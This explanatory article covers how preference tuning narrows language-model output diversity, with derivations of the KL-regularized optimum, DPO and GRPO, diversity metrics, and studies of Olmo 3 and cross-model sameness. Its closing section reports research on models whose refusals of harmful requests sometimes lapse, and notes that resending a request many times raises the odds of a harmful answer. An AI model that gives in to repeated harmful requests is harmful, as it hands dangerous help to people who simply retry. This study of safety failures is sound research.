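# Can preference tuning cut harmful variability while keeping useful diversity?

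## What preference tuning does to the range of a model's answers

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of its answers are better. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and it does much to turn that text predictor into an assistant people want to use. It also tends to make the model's answers less varied. A tuned model asked for a riddle ten times will often give two or three riddles, reworded. When the loss of variety is large, researchers call it diversity collapse or mode collapse.

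In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave twenty tuned models 1,100 open-ended prompts, drew ten answers to each prompt from each model, and counted how many a user would find meaningfully different. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The researchers also answered a subset of the prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, even though the researchers all worked or studied at one institution. These models are now well out of date. The results also don't show whether preference tuning caused the lack of variety, because the benchmark included no untuned models.

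Whether narrowing is bad depends on the prompt. For example, a model should give the same date every time it is asked when the Berlin Wall fell. Knowing exactly what tuning narrows would help show whether it could narrow one kind of answer and leave another kind alone.

### Probabilities, samples and temperature

A language model does not hold one stored answer to each prompt. Given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

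$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_i \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_i$ its $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi$ the model, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities for the next token, appends it and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

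Sampling at temperature $t$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At $t = 0.5$ they become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At $t = 2$ they become 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. As $t$ approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 1. Two related settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

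Raising the temperature mostly fails to fix sameness, because the setting acts on every token alike and so affects spelling as well as plot. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Both sample stories in the paper featured a "Dr. Amelia" with an ailing father. At a temperature of 1.4, the relatives changed, but one of the two stories broke down into non-words and fragments of computer code.

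Raising the temperature may also do little to restore variety after tuning. If tuning has given one name a probability of 0.999 and its only alternative 0.001, a temperature of 1.4 lowers the first to only about 0.993. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* goes further and calls the setting useless on collapsed models. Some users cannot adjust it at all. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, warns in its documentation that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

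Lowering the temperature has its own drawback, which Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They scored models on human-written text using log loss, which is high when a model gives some of that text very low probability. Lowering the temperature from 1 towards 0.8 made the models' output less random but raised their log loss, so they covered less of the range of human writing. The instruction-tuned versions of the same models also had less random output and higher log loss than the base models, with no change of temperature. But instruction tuning usually combines supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

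### How judgements change the probabilities

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training sequence, which starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write or select good answers, and the model is trained to imitate them by raising the probability of each token in them. If the examples contain many different stories, the model gets some practice at telling different stories.

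Next comes a reward model, a second network that gives an answer a score. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

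A gap of zero means a coin flip. Developers fit the scores $r$ to the annotators' choices, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable. They don't maximise the score alone. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model samples, and the second is the KL penalty. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which this stage starts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: the reward model is only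 accurate near the answers it learned from, and the penalty is supposed to preserve diversity and stop the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal tuned model $\pi^*$ gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of reward divided by $\beta$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) restates the proof that this model is optimal. For any model $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

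For the range of answers, the useful version compares two answers to one prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two answers earn the same reward, tuning leaves the ratio between them where it was. If their rewards differ, even slightly, a small $\beta$ blows the difference up. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Here is what the two ends of that range do to three answers with nearly equal rewards:

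| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Tuned, β = 0.1 | Tuned, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.36 | under 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.59 | over 0.999 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a reward gap of 0.1 means that annotators prefer B to A 52.5% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, B nevertheless ends up with almost all the probability, which is why Slocum and colleagues hold that the formula favours majority tastes. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. The formula also describes the optimum, which real training approaches but may never reach.

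*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which drives the model towards the top-scoring outcome. The KL penalty opposes this by pulling the model back towards the reference model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a theoretical analysis of planning tasks, where diversity kept declining during training without a penalty. Adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy somewhat, because valid steps that were improbable under the base model stayed improbable. A penalty of this kind can only preserve variety the reference model already had.

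DPO, the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same target by another road. They solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley–Terry equation. Since only the gap between two rewards matters there, the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs of answers, $y_w$ preferred and $y_l$ rejected:

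$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. But it keeps the same $\beta$ and the same ideal solution, so the table above also applies to DPO.

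GRPO keeps the sampling. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces a group of answers to one question and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the version with a checker in place of a reward model. An answer $i$ earns $R_i = 1$ if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't, and its "advantage" is

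$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. With four answers of which one is right, the right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less so, again with a KL penalty to a reference model. Two right answers in the same group get the same advantage, however different they are. But a common right answer turns up in more groups than a rare one, so it collects more of these pushes and becomes more common still. The remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* is to divide each outcome's reward by its probability, which cancels the head start.

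### Counting words and counting meanings

The oldest way to put a number on spread is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and $\log n$ when $n$ outcomes share it equally. Token entropy is the entropy of the next token at one position in the text, and output entropy is the entropy of whole answers. A weakness of both is that they count a change of wording as a change of answer.

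Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to avoid this problem. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy over groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, which they test with a smaller language model. They checked that model against 300 hand-labelled answers, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of trivia questions and 95.5% on a set of reading questions.

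Their small example asks for the capital of France and supposes that a model says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The first token of each answer settles which answer it will be, so all the token-level uncertainty sits there, and it comes to 0.94. Merge the two ways of saying Paris and the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.33. The same set run through other common measures, taking ten samples in exactly those proportions, gives this:

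| Measure | Every wording counts as different | Only meanings count |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 3 | 2 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Effective number (Vendi score) | 2.57 | 1.38 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.64 | 0.20 |

Replacing "London" with "Paris, of course" changes nothing in the middle column, because the wording varies as much as before. In the right-hand column, the two counts fall to 1 and the other two measures fall to zero, because all the answers now have the same meaning.

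The lower two rows need explaining. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, built so that similar texts get similar lists. Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of answers. (The table uses the crudest possible distance, 1 for different and 0 for same. Real embeddings fall in between.) The Vendi score comes from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*. For $n$ answers one fills an $n \times n$ grid $K$ with the similarity of every pair, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and computes

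$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the answers are the same, to $n$, the number of answers, when no two have anything in common. One can read it as the effective number of different answers, or modes, which makes it easier to interpret than an average distance. With two equally common and completely different kinds of answer, the average distance over a large sample is 0.5. With four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. Each doubling of the number of kinds therefore adds less to the average distance, while the Vendi score doubles.

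Mean pairwise distance is still the most used embedding measure of diversity. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) classifies 21 such measures and tests them on collections where the number of categories, how evenly items fell into them and how far apart the categories lay could be controlled separately. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three. But each collection held 10,000 items, and studies of tuned models often use ten answers to a prompt, so the ranking may not apply to those studies.

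None of these measures accounts for what a user cares about, which functional diversity is meant to capture directly. NoveltyBench counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with the same plot and new character names counts as the same story. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the held-back pairs, which makes it useful, but its count for any single prompt is still very noisy.

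*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures with people's judgements of whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Across 105 pairs, the correlation was 0.63 for vocabulary, 0.78 for embeddings and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. Language models told what sort of difference matters for the task reached 0.90 to 0.94. On questions with a single correct answer, the correlation fell to 0.25 for vocabulary and 0.43 for embeddings. The test was small, with 15 pairs per type of task, but the Paris example would lead us to expect these measures to do poorly on such questions, where researchers most need to know whether the answers agree.

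### Where the variation sits

The measures so far compare repeated samples from one prompt. A model's answers can also vary between paraphrases of a prompt, which resampling alone can miss. Suppose a model answers "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" with 1989 every time, and "What year did the Wall in Berlin come down?" with 1990 every time. Each phrasing has a semantic entropy of zero, but the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the randomness between samples but not the sensitivity to wording. Zhang and colleagues treat resampling and paraphrasing as separate ways of getting different answers, and it makes sense to keep them separate when the aim is agreement.

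A single answer can also contain a range of viewpoints. Slocum and colleagues imagine a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, on which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage and the rest divide over three other policies. One model might name a single policy each time, in proportion to its support, while another might describe all four in every answer. By any measure that compares samples, the second model has collapsed, but a reader who asks only once sees more of the disagreement from it than from the first.

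With that in hand, consider three prompts.

A model's answers to "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" should all have the same meaning across samples and paraphrases of the question, though their wording can vary. But a model that always says 1990 is perfectly consistent and still wrong. Its error may also be harder to catch, because its answers have no semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers vary in meaning. Semantic entropy is a useful warning sign of errors, and Kuhn and colleagues found that it predicted whether a model's answers were right better than comparable measures did.

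A model should refuse every request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Rare failures matter far more here than average behavior. If a model complies with probability 0.01, someone who sends the request 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The entropy of the model's decisions can be close to zero despite this risk. The refusals can differ in tone, or in what safer help they offer, without any harm.

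A model asked ten times to "write a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member" should produce close to ten different stories, all worth reading. The characters, troubles and endings should differ, not just the names. Jain and colleagues use differences of this sort to classify tasks into eight categories, each with its own definition of variety.

In theory, the exponential formula can deliver all three, because it applies to each prompt separately. If wrong dates and dangerous instructions get much lower rewards than the right date and the refusal, and all good stories get the same reward, the tuned model will be narrow on the first two prompts and as broad among good stories as its reference model was. In practice, reward models don't score good stories equally, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the differences. A real model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so what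 it learns on one can affect its answers to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports this effect during reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. As the model settled on its answers to the questions it had solved, it also gave fewer different answers than the base model to questions it had not yet solved, where no correct answer had been rewarded and more guesses would have been useful. All of those questions had right answers, so the result does not establish that training a model on dates will make its stories less varied, but it does mean we can't assume that narrowing stays confined to the prompts that caused it.

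## Olmo 3 and the stages at which variety is lost

Post-training usually runs in several stages, and it is hard to tell from a finished model which of them narrowed its answers. The first well-known attempt to do so, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, misidentified the stage. It described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept returning to the same few answers, such as strongly favouring 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The post attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference tuning that uses a reward model, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same feedback data, essentially fine-tuning on highly rated samples.

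Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had actually trained with RLHF, and the preference for 97 disappeared. Across four prompts, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. The post also gave a theoretical reason to doubt that RLHF causes more mode collapse than ordinary fine-tuning does. RLHF includes a KL penalty, which limits how far entropy can move from the base model's, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. One commenter replied that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. Another model, trained with rewards for positive sentiment, was known for ending every story with a wedding party. Such a model could have many possible next words at each step and still end every story the same way.

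*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled comparison by Kirk and colleagues (2023), who trained 7-billion-parameter models to write summaries. Reinforcement learning reduced the variety of both words and meanings relative to supervised fine-tuning, but this comparison doesn't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured both steps and found that they affect next-token predictions and whole outputs differently, which supports the commenter's distinction.

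### Three training lines from one base model

The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models after every stage of post-training, along with the training data. This allowed Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, to measure each stage separately. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each: the base model and 12 models derived from it.

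Three of the descendants form the Think line, whose models reason in writing before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked examples from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The line then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Three more form the Instruct line, whose models answer directly. This line went through the same sequence of methods, but its supervised examples came from a wider mix of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The other six, called RL-Zero, went from the base model to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

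Karouzos and colleagues tested every version on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure was the mean pairwise distance between embeddings. Averaged over the tasks, this is how much of the base model's variety survived:

| Stage | Think: share left (change) | Instruct: share left (change) |
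|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 38% (−62) | 62% (−38) |
| After DPO | 34% (−4) | 39% (−23) |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% (+4) | 34% (−5) |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety. The base model gave about 3.4 different kinds of answer per prompt, as measured by the Vendi score, and the two finished models gave about 1.8.

In the Think line, preference tuning reduced variety only a little because supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of it. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more than a third of the variety that was left. The −38 for Instruct is easy to misread because that line's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model after its own supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. Variety had therefore fallen to 38% and climbed back to 62% before DPO began. Apparently, further fine-tuning on broader examples can restore some variety.

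RL-Zero's 93% may not be good news for reinforcement learning, because most of these models hadn't changed much in other ways either. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they got 50% to 61% right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. It isn't very surprising that training preserved most of the variety in their answers when it had little effect on quality.

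Think and Instruct used the same training methods in the same order but lost variety at different points, so the method alone can't determine where the loss happens. Karouzos and colleagues go further and attribute the difference to the training data, particularly to Think's reliance on two teachers. The design can't establish that, because the lines also differ in their kinds of examples, whether those examples contain written reasoning, their DPO pairs, and the model from which supervised fine-tuning began. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on examples from two teachers and the other on examples from ten. Karouzos and colleagues themselves call for experiments that change the data directly.

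Both lines also finished at nearly the same level, so broader data may only have delayed the loss. These results all come from one model family at one size. In some small DPO and GRPO runs on other models, functional diversity did not collapse.

### Which answers became more alike

The averages cover very different tasks. These are the losses in embedding distance between the base model and each finished model on six of them:

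| Task | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM (contested topics) | −78% | −78% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −79% | −67% |
| WildBench (real user requests) | −48% | −65% |
| XSum (news summaries) | −80% | −82% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −63% | −63% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | −70% | −55% |

Karouzos and colleagues single out the steep losses on PRISM and TruthfulQA, and argue that two teachers can't represent the range of perspectives that such questions need. But news summaries lost just as much variety, and Instruct, which had broader data, ended up as narrow as Think on PRISM. The figures therefore don't show that training reduces variety more on value-laden questions, or that the number of teachers caused the loss. They do show that training didn't specially protect variety on these questions, which matters because readers lose more when answers about a contested topic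 converge than when news summaries do.

TruthfulQA differs in that its questions have true answers. The base model was right 10.0% of the time and Think 8.6%. Training made the answers far more consistent without making them more correct. Taking the most common of 16 answers lowered Think's score to 6.9%, because that answer was often the misconception in question.

Think's answers to the story prompts were more varied in wording than the base model's but less varied in meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Part of the increase in distinct wording may come from the base model repeating phrases within a single answer, which Conjecture also noticed in an earlier base model. Still, the pattern recurred across open-ended tasks. The stories also got better, with the judge preferring those of both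 finished models to the base model's about 97% of the time.

By one measure, some disagreement seems to have survived. Karouzos and colleagues used another model to judge whether pairs of answers supported or contradicted each other, on a scale where 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, so Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a range of opinions or incoherence.

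### Separating lost errors from lost ideas

Suppose a model answers a maths question 16 times. Eight answers are right and use the same method, and the other eight are each wrong in a different way. Training that fixes the errors will make the answers much more alike without removing any correct method. This is an improvement, but it looks like collapse on an ordinary diversity measure.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks on which software can check the answers. They marked each of the 16 answers right or wrong. They then calculated the mean distance between all the answers, $D_a$, and the mean distance between the correct ones only, $D_c$, for prompts with at least two correct answers. If tuning only removes errors, $D_a$ falls and $D_c$ stays put. If $D_c$ falls too, the correct answers have also become more alike. A natural way to express the share of the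 loss that is genuine narrowing is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

IFEval tests whether answers obey instructions that software can verify, such as constraints on format. MBPP is a set of short programming problems. The figures for the base model and for Think were:

| | IFEval, base | IFEval, Think | MBPP, base | MBPP, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
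| Correct answers | 45% | 79% | 19% | 44% |
| Distance, all answers ($D_a$) | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.291 | 0.089 |
| Distance, correct answers ($D_c$) | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.196 | 0.064 |

Karouzos and colleagues report that genuine narrowing accounted for 83.4% of the loss on IFEval and 38% on MBPP. Applying the formula to the figures in the table gives about 95% and 65%. The paper may have averaged over prompts or models differently, but the gap is large enough that the exact shares are unreliable. Either way, the share is higher on IFEval, which makes sense. An IFEval answer counts as correct if it meets the stated constraints, which leave its content open, so there is more legitimate variety to lose than on a programming problem.

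On HumanEval, another programming test, the paper puts genuine narrowing below 10%. The unfiltered measure can be misleading there. One RL-Zero model solved 66% of the problems, and its answers looked slightly more varied than the base model's, with a $D_a$ of 0.439 against 0.411. But its correct answers were less varied, with a $D_c$ of 0.071 against 0.123, so the apparent variety came from the errors.

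$D_c$ covers different prompts for different models, which is a weakness of the method. For a base model that gets 19% of answers right, it covers mostly problems that are easy for that model, while for the tuned model it also includes harder ones. Comparing the models only on prompts that both can solve would be fairer.

Narrowing was useful on GSM8K. The base model produced at least one right answer in 16 tries on 95% of the problems, so it could already solve nearly all of them some of the time. A majority vote over its 16 answers raised its score from 56% to 80%. Think was right on 93% of first tries, and voting added only 0.4 points. Post-training had made an occasional ability reliable, and users who wanted the right answer lost little from the reduced variety.

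### Counting only usable answers

Shypula and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that preference-tuned models give more variety than supervised ones. They asked how many different, usable answers someone gets from a fixed number of tries.

They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that described only the input a function would receive, and drew 32 programs per task from each model. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned identical outputs, even if their code differed. The simplest version of their score, effective semantic diversity, divides the number of different valid programs by the number of programs drawn.

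If a supervised model writes 32 programs, of which 10 are valid, and the valid ones have 9 distinct behaviors, its score is 9/32, or 0.28. If a preference-tuned model also writes 32 programs, but 24 are valid and they have 14 distinct behaviors, it scores 14/32, or 0.44. In this example, preference tuning has made the valid programs more repetitive, since the distinct share falls from 90% to 58%, but the user is better off with 14 different valid programs to choose from instead of 9.

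The actual results follow this pattern. Shypula and colleagues compared Llama and Tülu models from the same families, and also ran 100 story prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging quality and similarity. The table gives the change from supervised to preference-tuned models in standard deviations:

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
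| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Variety among valid programs only | −1.31 | not reported |

For programs, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The difference between supervised models and DPO models was small and not statistically significant.

The story result depends heavily on the formula, which multiplies the quality scores of two stories by their dissimilarity. If both stories' quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the product of their quality scores rises from 0.25 to 0.64, so they could lose about 60% of their dissimilarity before the overall score fell below its original value. Whether this is the right tradeoff between quality and variety is a matter of taste. The quality scores also came from a language model.

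As printed, the pairwise formula for programs counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same valid program 16 times and 16 broken ones would score 0.52, although the user would have only one working program. This may be a misprint, and the simpler count of different valid programs doesn't have this problem.

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. When they look only at good answers, on code and on the checkable tasks, both find that those answers become more alike. Shypula and colleagues add that a user may still be better off, because there are more good answers. But once nearly all of a model's answers are usable, further tuning can't add many more, and any narrowing is simply a loss.

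### Variety that the chat format suppresses

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that changes at inference time, when people use the model, can't undo it alone. Their evidence comes from making the Think models answer without reasoning first. On 12 of the 15 tasks, variety barely rose or fell. It did recover on the three summarisation tasks, although the paper states that it recovered nowhere. On summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries were much worse. The judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so much of the recovered variety was probably useless.

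Removing the chat template increased variety more. The template is a set of markers that software adds to a user's message to show where it ends and where the assistant's answer should start. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks. Variety was higher without it in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, removing it doubled the mean distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's completions from 0.19 to 0.38. Plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" still reduced variety, so the special markers are only part of the cause.

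One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning. It showed the effect too, and the distance on the same stories rose from 0.39 to 0.56. That fits the Olmo 3 result that supervised fine-tuning alone can reduce the variety of a model's output.

Dropping the template isn't a practical way to restore variety, because Yun and colleagues found that models did best on maths and instruction following when the format matched their training. Extra variety can also include more bad answers. But the experiment shows that the same weights can give narrow answers in one context and broader ones in another, which is roughly what a model would need to be consistent about dates and inventive about stories. It varied only the format, and a model would have to learn to respond to the kind of question instead.

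### Sameness across many models

The Olmo 3 results concern one model family. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 70 models, each of which answered 100 open-ended requests from real conversations 50 times. For the 25 models examined most closely, the average similarity between a model's own answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on an embedding scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both opened descriptions of a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Using several models may therefore add less variety than one would hope. Jiang and colleagues did not try to establish whether pretraining, preference tuning or something else caused the similarity.

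They did test a possible contributor by having 25 people rate each answer and comparing the ratings with reward models' scores. The scores agreed less with the ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed with one another. With a small $\beta$, even arbitrary gaps between the scores of equally good stories could narrow the range of a tuned model's answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 sounds worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues compared their figure with scores for answers to unrelated prompts, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, and they now describe that comparison only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically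 scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so some of the convergence is real, but a good part of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the earlier result. The pool also included older models such as GPT-4o, so the average could hide some improvement in the newest ones. For time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. The river is a very old human metaphor too, and it isn't clear how many people would choose it. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small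 pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

They then reworded the request in five ways, for example by telling the model to think of the metaphor most models would choose and pick something else. All five raised the embedding measures. Under the strongest two, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Post-training can also make models harder to steer towards a requested spread of answers, which may limit what rewording can achieve.

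## Refusals that change from one sample to the next

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models' refusals of harmful requests lapse. Larsen sent 876 such requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests were direct, with no tricks to get past the models' training. Each model answered every request 20 times, using four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each temperature. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

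Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's answers that have the most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of answers to request $p$ with label $c$, and $N$ is 20. The index is 1 when all the answers have the same label and about a third when the three labels are equally common. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers have the same label.

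| Model | Requests with more than one label | Mean index | Answers that refused | More than one label at temperature 0 | More than one label at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 0.965 | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 0.944 | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 0.938 | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 0.938 | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

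The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of requests. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help, which may matter less. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with a changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4% across the models.

Raising the temperature made the decisions less stable. The average share of requests with more than one label across models rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. These figures come from five answers per request, so they aren't comparable with the 20-answer figures. The mean index fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, since most requests got the same label every time at any temperature.

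At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 produced the same text all five times on only 17.6% of requests, and Llama on 73.4%, although this setting should in principle give identical answers. Larsen suspects the variation comes from small differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic.

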